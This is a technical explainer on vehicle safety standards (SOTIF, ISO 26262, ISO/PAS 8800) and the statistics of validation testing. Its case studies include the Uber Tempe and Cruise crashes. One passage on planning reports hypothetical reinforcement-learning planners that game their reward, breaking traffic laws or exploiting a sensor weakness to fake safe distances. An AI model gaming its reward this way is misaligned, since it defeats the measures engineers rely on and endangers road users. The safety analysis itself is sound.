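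These results treat each frame as independent evidence, but frames from one recording show nearly the same cars and weather. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis with whole recordings as the unit. To show that a threshold meets the 1% limit, they would have needed at least 299 recordings without a wrong detection to choose it and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings and the KITTI set has 45, too few to show whether any threshold met the 1% limit after a change of conditions.

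The error rates are also weak evidence of how production cars perform. The nuScenes networks had completed only about half of their planned training, and their merged detections matched just 40% of the marked cars. The clear and rainy recordings also differed in location and traffic. The study provides stronger evidence that a safeguard tuned in good conditions needs to be tested separately in bad ones.

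### A pedestrian between parked cars

A function can also fail when its sensors and detector perform as well as they can. In a hypothetical case from Nolte and colleagues, an automated car drives along a city street past parked vehicles, and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. The car follows its lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake.

In this analysis, the functional insufficiency is the car's inability to predict the behaviour of hidden pedestrians. It stems from an insufficiency of specification, because the engineers never specified that parts of the street may be out of view and contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such a hidden area. The hazardous behaviour is keeping to the lane at a speed that would be safe on an open road.

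The prediction can determine whether the car hits the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second to react before it brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, it stops after about 8.5 metres. At 50 km/h, it has only 3 metres left when braking begins, and hits the pedestrian at about 43 km/h. A better detector would hardly help, since nobody is visible until the last moment, so the car has to slow down beforehand because someone might be there.

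Nolte and colleagues propose including hidden areas in the car's model of its surroundings and requiring the car to respond to hidden road users. If the function uses machine learning, its training data also need labelled examples of hidden areas. They stress that the original gap does not depend on the type of software, since a planner with handwritten rules would make the same mistake if nobody had specified hidden pedestrians.

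### Wrong plans from correct perception

A planner can also choose badly when the list of objects and the predictions are both correct. Some planners learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions in training and receives a numerical reward for good results. Engineers write the reward, and the software can learn to collect it in ways they did not intend. Salay and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In one, a car breaks traffic laws because its reward favours arriving early. In the other, a car loses points for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors, so that the measured distance no longer shows how close it is. They trace both examples to faults in the reward, which would place them under ISO 26262.

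Sometimes the plan is reasonable but surprises other people. An automated car may stop for a yellow light when the driver behind expects it to continue. This could be an example of the "divergent human expectations" in ISO's 2022 list. The harm depends partly on what human drivers have learned to expect from each other.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system, which used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

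NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system computed in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
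| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The system tracked her until the car hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The changing labels seriously disrupted path prediction because the software discarded an object's earlier positions and treated it as new whenever its category changed. The software normally predicted a path by combining those positions with a typical goal for the object's category. The discarded positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road toward the car's lane. Without them, the software relied on its assumptions about categories, expecting a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane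 and treating "other" objects as stationary.

Classifying the person correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the designers had not set the software to assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from crosswalks. The software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operator training covered jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

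At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and the software registered an emergency, which triggered a one-second delay. Uber had added this delay, called *action suppression*, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software held off braking during that second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

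Besides delaying braking, Uber's software limited how quickly it could build up, to 5 m/s² of extra deceleration per second. A simple calculation suggests that immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h under this limit, and to about 37 km/h under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash. Earlier recognition would have made a much larger difference.

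The Volvo also had factory emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. Uber and Volvo were concerned that the radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between two competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

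The operator was the last safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one months earlier, and it rarely checked the cabin camera recordings.

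The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. NTSB did not use the terms of ISO 21448, whose first version appeared ten months later, but they fit the events closely:

| Link in the chain | Place in the SOTIF model |
|---|---|
| A person pushes a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk | Triggering condition |
| The software cannot settle on a category for her | Performance insufficiency |
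| It discards her earlier positions at each change of category | Insufficiency of specification |
| It has no crossing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Insufficiency of specification |
| The planner receives a wrong path for her | Output insufficiency |
| The design delays braking and rules out hard braking that would only soften a crash | Insufficiency of specification |
| The car drives on toward her without braking in time | Hazardous behaviour |
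| The operator watches her phone | Indirect misuse |
| Nothing in the car detects this and alerts her | Functional insufficiency in monitoring the operator |

Only one of the driving software's insufficiencies, the unstable classification, looks typical of a trained model. The others were rules that people had chosen, and an engineer could have found them by reading the design. Better training might have prevented this crash, but the car would still have been poorly equipped to handle other objects that were hard to classify.

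After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the category changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting her. This shows that Uber had fixed a scenario it now knew about. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

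The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### The Cruise crash

Driverless taxis have no operator to correct them. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car then tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged the pedestrian. According to the filing quoted in Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged*, the system had "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", an impact from the side.

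Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions because it takes the car out of traffic. Here, the system misread the type of collision and chose to pull over with a person on the ground in its path, which was dangerous. Cruise's description of the defect, as quoted by NHTSA, refers to a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of the AV". In SOTIF terms, this position is probably part of the triggering condition, and the wrong collision type is the output insufficiency. It is unclear whether a trained model produced the wrong type. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which contains the information Cruise submitted, lists only "NR" in the field for the cause.

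Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26 and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. All of them ran the same software, and Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) put the share with the defect at 100%. Cruise estimated that without the corrected software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a test fleet could drive for years without encountering such a case.

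## What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI components

A car's recognition software may detect a van that is not there because the trained network misjudged the scene, a chip is defective, the code contains an error, or training images were wrongly labelled. ISO 26262 provides measures for chip faults, and ISO 21448 provides a method for dealing with misjudgements, but neither gives much detail on how to specify training data or how to argue that a trained model is safe enough for its intended use. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, covers all of these causes together.

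### Scope

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of AI systems, and it extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI in functions that do not depend on interpreting the vehicle's surroundings. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a similar case, software that estimates the charge left in a battery, and applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the system has no complex sensors.

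ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model as a construct that produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge", as Nolte and colleagues quote it. This covers a trained sign classifier but not a handwritten rule that every stationary object wider than 1.5 metres is a vehicle. Nolte and colleagues find this definition more useful than the one in the EU's AI Act, which they think could include any sufficiently complex rule-based program.

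ISO/PAS 8800 begins after a team has analysed the vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and allocated safety requirements to the AI component. It does not cover hazard analysis.

### Sorting AI errors by cause

The table applies this division to the camera software of the automatic emergency braking (AEB) system.

| Cause | Example | Measures that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault in the car | A flipped bit changes one of the network's learned numbers | ISO 26262, hardware |
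| Bug in the deployment software | The car's program swaps red and blue before passing on the image | ISO 26262, software |
| Bug in the training software | A script attaches each label to the next image | ISO 26262's rules on software tools, extended by clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Mislabelled data | People have labelled some large signs as vans | The SOTIF approach, extended by the dataset requirements in clause 11 |
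| Correctly trained network that still errs | The network mistakes the sign on the bend for a van | The SOTIF approach, extended by clauses on requirements, design, testing and analysis |

A network stores what it has learned in *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. In a common 32-bit format, one flipped bit can change a weight of 0.5 by less than a millionth or turn it into a number with 39 digits. The computer can detect this damage by comparing a checksum of the stored weights with the original, which doesn't require anyone to understand the network. The usual hardware measures therefore still work. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, lists ISO 26262 compliance as a requirement for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". But Abbaspour and colleagues point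 out that many parts that support machine learning, including AI accelerator chips, are rated only QM, so the strict hardware targets do not apply to them.

Engineers can find the swapped colours by running the same image on a development computer and in the car. This comparison does not reveal a training bug, because both computers use the same wrong weights. Companies therefore need separate evidence that their training tools work.

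If training data is mislabelled, the network learns the wrong labels even though the training program and the car's computer both work correctly. The remedy is better labelling rules and checks. When a correctly trained network still makes errors, there is no labelling mistake to correct.

All five causes can produce the same ghost van. An investigator could start by running the recorded image through an undamaged copy of the network on another computer. If the van disappears, the problem is probably in the car's hardware or deployment software. If it remains, replacing the car's computer will not remove it.

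### From a missed stop sign to a dataset requirement

Hawkins follows a single hazard, an automated car that fails to stop at a stop sign, down to the images that engineers must collect.

| Level | Requirement in the example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| AI component | Detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position |
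| Network | Score at least 0.90 for mean average precision, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness |
| Dataset | Include images of every viable combination of these conditions |

The first step converts a distance into a probability. Suppose the car may miss one stop sign per 1,000 miles (Hawkins gives no figure) and passes 500 in that distance. It must recognise 499 of every 500 signs. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the network can miss it in some of them. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, or 173 frames at 30 frames a second, and 5% of those is about nine frames.

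The 95% figure does not guarantee that the car recognises 499 signs in 500. A network could average 95% over all frames while detecting 19 signs perfectly and never detecting the twentieth. The team also has to specify how many frames the car needs for each sign, a step that Hawkins assigns to the system architect.

False detections are also a hazard, and Hawkins appears to allow them in up to 1% of frames that contain no sign. At 30 frames a second, that would allow about one every three seconds, so the planner must not brake because of a detection in a single frame.

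*Mean average precision* is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many real signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. Engineers measure fit by dividing the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. Hawkins warns that a team must justify the link between mean average precision and the requirements stated in metres. For a sign 0.75 metres wide, a sideways error of 1.2 metres leaves no overlap. An error of 1.2 metres in the distance ahead is much harder to detect, because at 80 metres it changes the size of the box by only 1.5%.

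Hawkins then sets five example requirements for the data:

- The images must be representative of those from the car's own camera.
- They must show only signs found on UK roads.
- Each labelled box must contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it.
- Every type of sign must appear equally often.
- The images must cover each viable combination of conditions.

The same method leads from Nolte and colleagues' hidden pedestrian to a requirement for labelled occluded areas.

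These requirements expose problems that a test score might not. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, and the team removes those with signs not used in the UK. This satisfies the second requirement but does not add British signs missing from the German images. Coverage is also difficult. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the dataset's 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset, although some combinations, such as strong glare in dense fog, are not viable.

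The team fills gaps with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. People check random samples of these images. Some of the verification images are also synthetic, and if the same tools produce both sets, the network may do better on artificial rain than on real rain.

### Verification, the assurance argument and operation

The team in Hawkins's example trains many candidate networks and selects one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People who did not develop the network assemble the verification images, including combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report such limits to the developers of the surrounding system,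 who might allow the car to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

An *assurance argument* connects this work to the claim that the AI component is safe enough. Hawkins builds it in five parts: the safety requirements from the vehicle, the requirements for the network, the data, the choice and training of the model, and the test results. Each part makes a claim and identifies the evidence for it. For example, the recordings come from a different camera than the car's, so the argument must include evidence that the two cameras are comparable. A reviewer can challenge that claim directly, which would be difficult with only a test score.

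*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes this argument as work that continues throughout the system's life cycle. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the period after release, when companies collect field data and periodically re-evaluate the argument. If they retrain the network, they have to validate and approve it again before installing it in cars.

### A second perception path

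Engineers can also design the surrounding system to reduce the effect of a network's errors. An annex to ISO's final draft lists redundancy and the handling of unfamiliar data among the possible measures. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that uses both.

Its main perception path runs several trained models on different sensors. A *function monitor* compares the objects they detect and excludes a model whose results differ too much from the others'. It checks only a zone around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The sensors have different ranges, so comparing every distant object would cause constant false alarms.

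A fallback path with no trained model backs this up. It groups nearby lidar points into clusters and applies fixed rules about size and shape, treating a rectangle as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. Its rules do not depend on training images, so gaps in the training data should not affect it.

Aslam and colleagues tested the function monitor with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle. When the box entered the monitored zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop.

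The test used only two models, so no majority vote could settle which was right. Stopping was reasonable in a car park with a box ahead, but stopping for a harmless poster on a highway would be the unneeded braking that AEB developers try to avoid. The comparison also fails if both models make the same mistake, because their outputs then match.

The fallback can also fail. Heavy rain can degrade the lidar data that both paths use, and fixed shapes cover only the cases engineers anticipated. For example, a rule based on an upright cylinder could fail to identify a person lying on the road.

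### A monitor for unfamiliar input

The *anomaly monitor* in the same design is meant to switch the car to the fallback path when the camera image does not resemble the training data. One method uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

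In the second car-park test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The training data included pedestrians but none in this position. The monitor flagged the person as an anomaly, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the scene. After retraining on the recording, the perception model recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

This shows that the cycle of detecting, recording and retraining can work for one staged scene, but not that the model would recognise other people lying in other positions. Without the alarm, safety depends on the ordinary planner braking for the person, which the test did not cover. Aslam and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative. They tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the fallback path.

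Such a monitor can miss errors or raise false alarms. It may reconstruct an unfamiliar object well and raise no alarm. It may also miss errors on familiar input, since the classifier can get the sign on the bend wrong even if it looks like thousands of training images. False alarms add up quickly because the monitor checks every frame.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a run-time monitor and treats it as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor detects failures of the AI component, triggers a safe state and logs the violations to help engineers improve the model. Its role in the safety case is clear, but developers still need to know what share of failures it detects. This share is harder to measure for unfamiliar scenes than for memory faults, because nobody has a complete list of the scenes.

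### How perception teams cope with changing requirements

The method in ISO/PAS 8800 depends on written requirements that match the current system. Saeeda and Abraham's 16 interviews give some idea of how far this is true in practice. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the interviewees came from carmakers, parts suppliers, data-labelling firms and research institutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and reached an agreement of 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

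New functions often brought requirements that nobody wrote down. When software that detects objects also begins to predict their paths, engineers need limits for prediction accuracy, confidence and reaction time. If the documents omit these limits, testers have no criterion for passing or failing the function. Requirements also varied by market. One engineering manager said that individual countries were adjusting tests that had once come only from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme.

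One interviewee, a machine-learning engineer, accepted that an update might make the model worse at something if a more important improvement elsewhere justified it. Another, a solution architect, described calculating accuracy for all scenarios and using the worst result. Accepting such trade-offs lets development continue, but it can make the car more dangerous for one group of road users while average performance improves. A dataset requirement for each group would at least make that visible.

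Saeeda and Abraham recommend a register of overdue checks and a safety case that teams update each time they retrain the model. They did not test either measure. The interviews were about changing requirements, so they cannot show how serious this problem is compared with others, such as poor data or too little testing.

### Whether a process can show that a network is good enough

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a minimum accuracy for all networks. A company could complete every required activity, including defining its requirements and documenting its data, and still have a network that misses too many pedestrians. Critics can therefore object that evidence of careful work does not establish how well the network performs.

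ISO replies that the applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk in every case. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore relies on an assurance argument for each project. ISO has good reason not to prescribe one accuracy for all networks. A 95% detection rate per frame may be enough for a stop sign that is also on the car's map, but far too low for a child who is visible for half a second. The project still has to set its own targets and show that the network meets them, so in Hawkins's example a network that scored 0.85 would fail however well the team had documented it.

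This reply depends on having a sound target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, an assumption it says does not hold for level 3 systems. Nolte and colleagues similarly criticize the document for requiring traceability from the vehicle to the AI component without giving a specific method for achieving it. A team can therefore prove that its network scores 0.90 without having shown that this score is high enough to keep the vehicle's risk acceptable.

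Large language models make this harder because a carmaker may buy them from a provider that trained them for general use. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the risk that such a model responds too slowly and delays steering. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for these models. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on *value alignment*, or whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values.

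In October 2026, ISO registered projects for two parts of a full international standard to succeed ISO/PAS 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements that later parts can refine for methods such as machine learning. Work on a separate technical report, listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026. The report could provide more worked examples of how to derive a network's targets from the risk of the whole vehicle.

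## How the remaining risk is measured and tested

A neural network's error rate is meaningful only once someone has decided how much risk the whole vehicle may carry. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both require evidence that this risk is low enough, but accept different kinds.

Engineers calculate a failure rate for a hardware fault such as a broken memory cell and compare it with the hardware target, which is 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D. They don't check the result by driving the car for hundreds of millions of hours. A programming error has no such rate, so ISO 26262 requires evidence of rigorous work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists written safety requirements and several levels of testing among this evidence.

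Camera software can mistake a road sign for a van. No parts catalogue gives the rate of that mistake, which depends on the roads, the light and the training images, and careful development doesn't rule it out. Under ISO 21448, developers test the function in scenarios they know to be difficult. They then use statistics, often from long test drives, to estimate how often the function behaves dangerously in scenarios they don't know about.

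### Acceptance criteria

An *acceptance criterion* is the level below which the remaining risk counts as reasonable. In ISO's first example, developers use traffic statistics to derive a level of "one accident per X km". A criterion can also be a physical limit, such as one set by comparing a steering intervention with a gust of wind.

ISO leaves X open, so developers have to justify their own number. The standard names several principles they can use:

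| Principle | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|
| GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good") | The new system is at least as safe as a comparable one already in use |
| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes |
| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it is worth |
| MEM (minimal endogenous mortality) | The system does not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group with the lowest one |

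A system can satisfy one of these principles and fail another. An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that prevents a hundred crashes and causes ten has a positive risk balance, but it fails GAMAB if the previous model also prevented a hundred and caused only five.

An annex to ISO 21448 includes an example for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues reconstruct in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. In the example, AEB must not brake unnecessarily more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If the cars in a country cover 500 billion kilometres a year and have 250,000 rear-end collisions, the limit is one unnecessary braking per two million kilometres. Developers can make this limit stricter with a safety factor.

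This benchmark is strict because most unneeded braking does not lead to a collision, but lenient because it assumes that AEB could prevent every rear-end collision, which no system does.

### Validation targets

A *validation target* is a test result that developers use to argue they have met an acceptance criterion. ISO's examples are no hazardous behaviour during a Y-hour endurance run, or one hazardous behaviour of a certain severity in X parking manoeuvres. Targets depend on the market and the situations in which people will use the function. One criterion may need several targets.

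Abbaspour and colleagues recommend splitting the overall criterion into targets for classes of scenario, each with its own required coverage and statistical confidence. A single target can be too strict for some scenarios and too loose for others. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a learned driving planner with increasing amounts of sensor noise in six scenarios. A single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe failures, but does not derive that cap from a level of risk society would accept. Targets may also depend on conditions such as the weather. Patel and Jung reviewed earlier work on such targets and found no study that examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

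### From a rate of harm to a rate of hazardous behaviour

People rarely get hurt when AEB brakes without need, so waiting for injuries is a slow way to measure its risk. The annex to ISO 21448 therefore converts an acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues reproduce the formula in the standard's notation:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

A_H is the acceptable rate of harm, and R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour, which here is unneeded braking. P(E|HB) is the probability that the braking happens where it can hurt someone, for instance with a vehicle close behind. P(C|E) is the probability that the people involved then fail to control the situation, although C stands for controllability. P(S|C) is the probability that the resulting harm reaches the severity in question.

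Suppose the criterion allows one severe injury in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Suppose also that when the car brakes unnecessarily, another vehicle is close behind in one case out of ten, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of ten such cases, and one collision in a hundred causes a severe injury. The three probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁴, so the car may brake unnecessarily at a rate of 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours.

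Putze and colleagues object that the formula's notation leaves out some dependencies, since the severity of a collision can depend on how hard the car braked as well as on the lack of control. They also object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same harm. If unneeded braking and late braking share the limit equally in the example, each may occur at most once in 20,000 hours.

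Their last objection is to the claim that the probabilities are "known from field data". For an automated car, they depend partly on the car itself. A function that prefers highways will have trucks around it more often than one that avoids them, so figures from human drivers may not apply. An error in these probabilities directly changes the acceptable rate of unneeded braking. If the probability of a vehicle close behind is really 0.3, that rate falls to one in 30,000 hours.

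Putze and colleagues correct the formula by adding up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This is sounder, but developers then have to estimate and justify many more probabilities.

### The failure-free test

The annex then calculates how long a car must drive without hazardous behaviour to support the claim that it meets the limit. It assumes that instances of hazardous behaviour are independent and occur at a constant average rate R (a Poisson process), so the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−RT).

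A car that only just reaches the limit should have little chance of passing by luck. If developers want confidence C, they set that chance to 1 − C and solve for T:

T = −ln(1 − C) / R

Here C means statistical confidence, not controllability. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁴ unneeded braking events per hour requires about 30,000 hours of driving without one. Ten cars driving eight hours a day would need about a year.

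The test often fails systems that meet the limit. A car that brakes unnecessarily at half the allowed rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without an event, and a car that does so at a tenth of the allowed rate still fails about one time in four. Betschinske and colleagues point out that developers may not extend a failed test, because that would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Developers can decide before the test to allow one event, but the test then takes about 47,000 hours.

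Developers largely choose the required confidence level themselves. ISO 21448 sets no minimum, and its example uses 67%. The test would take about 11,000 hours at that level and about 46,000 at 99%. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) notes that the car industry sometimes uses only 50% for components.

The formula also holds only if the test driving resembles ordinary use. Thirty thousand hours on a dry motorway in Arizona are weak evidence of how a function will perform in Norwegian winters. The recorded events may also not be independent. If a test car passes the same misleading sign every morning, a series of events may have a single cause.

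### Billions of kilometres

Without the decomposition, developers would have to demonstrate the limit of 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour directly, which by the same formula would take 300 million hours of driving. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 340 years and, at an average of 40 km/h, would cover 12 billion kilometres.

Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for road deaths, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death. A hundred cars running around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At that speed, the benchmark corresponds to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is much looser than the limit in the example above.

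The figure of 275 million miles also assumes that nobody dies during the test. To measure a death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The measurement takes longer if the cars are safer. Aslam and colleagues cite a requirement of 6.62 billion kilometres for a highway driving function.

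Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Their figures for injuries are less discouraging, because at a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a failure-free test would take about four million miles. However, a real fleet is unlikely to drive that far without any injury.

### Cheaper tests and their assumptions

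Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including the decomposition of harm. Every saving depends on some further assumption:

| Method | Why it needs less driving | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Measure triggering conditions and the car's response to them separately | Both are more common than hazardous behaviour | The response is the same in all the data used |
| Test redundant channels separately | Each channel can have a less demanding target | The channels do not fail together |
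| Choose difficult routes | Problems appear sooner | Engineers know how rare those conditions are in ordinary driving |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are much more common than failures | Failures follow the same statistical pattern as near misses |
| Replay recordings through new software | The software needs no new drives | The sensors and their positions have not changed |
| Simulate a sample of scenarios | A computer can repeat rare scenarios many times | The scenarios cover the real road and the simulation matches it |

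Separating the trigger from the response can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the reduction is easy to overestimate. AEB software sometimes predicts a collision that is not going to happen, and a later check usually stops it from braking. Suppose the limit is still one unneeded braking in 10,000 hours, and at most one false prediction in a hundred leads to braking. The software may then make one false prediction every 100 hours, and a run of about 370 hours without a false prediction is enough to show that it meets this second limit.

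However, developers also need evidence for the figure of one in a hundred. For 95% confidence overall, they would have to see about 370 false predictions in a row that did not lead to braking. At one every 100 hours, collecting them would take 37,000 hours, longer than the original test. The method therefore saves testing time only if developers can use recordings from earlier cars. They must then show that the older recordings produce the same kinds of false prediction, and Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to do so.

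Test results from difficult routes need a correction because hazards are more common there than on ordinary roads. If misleading signs are ten times as common on the test route, engineers count each event the signs cause as a tenth of an event. This technique, called *importance sampling*, is common in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found no example of anyone using it to justify a shorter road test. A road has so many features that engineers may not know which one caused an event, and the correction is wrong if they choose one that was merely present.

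For scenario sampling, engineers begin with a description in words, such as "a car approaches a large sign on a bend in low sun". They give each quantity, such as the car's speed or the height of the sun, a range and choose specific values to simulate. They weight the results by how often the scenario occurs. If a car meets this scenario once every 50 hours and brakes unnecessarily in one of every thousand simulated variations, the scenario contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵ unneeded brakings per hour, a fifth of the permitted total.

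Engineers can simulate only some of the possible values. If the car behaves well with the sun at 5 and 10 degrees, they assume it also does at 7, which is not always true. Betschinske and colleagues also found no accepted threshold for how much of the range a team has to cover.

Some reductions in the required hours come purely from the choice of statistics. Bayesian methods begin with a *prior*, an assumption about how likely each failure rate is before the test, and update it with the results. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, again gives 30,000 hours. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and requires only about 19,000, although there is no extra evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

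They conclude that none of the ten approaches is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that no alternative can completely replace driving on real roads. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems, suggested that level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems. That much testing may be affordable, but the formula does not support the suggestion, because at level 3 the driver may not be attentive enough to correct the car's mistakes.

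### Generating rare scenarios

Random sampling produces mostly ordinary scenes. Hodge and colleagues instead use language models to look for unusual ones, with a system that runs on a laptop. One model takes the safety requirements and descriptions of the vehicle and its surroundings as input, and generates a scenario as structured text, including obstacle positions. A second, independent model critiques the scenario so that the first can improve it.

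A simulator then runs the scenario and measures how the vehicle performs. If the result is an edge case, the system creates similar scenarios to explore the weakness. Otherwise, it tries something different. Afterwards, it groups the results to identify which circumstances expose which weakness, which gives engineers a list of triggering conditions with the simulations that support them. Hodge and colleagues report that the system found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods.

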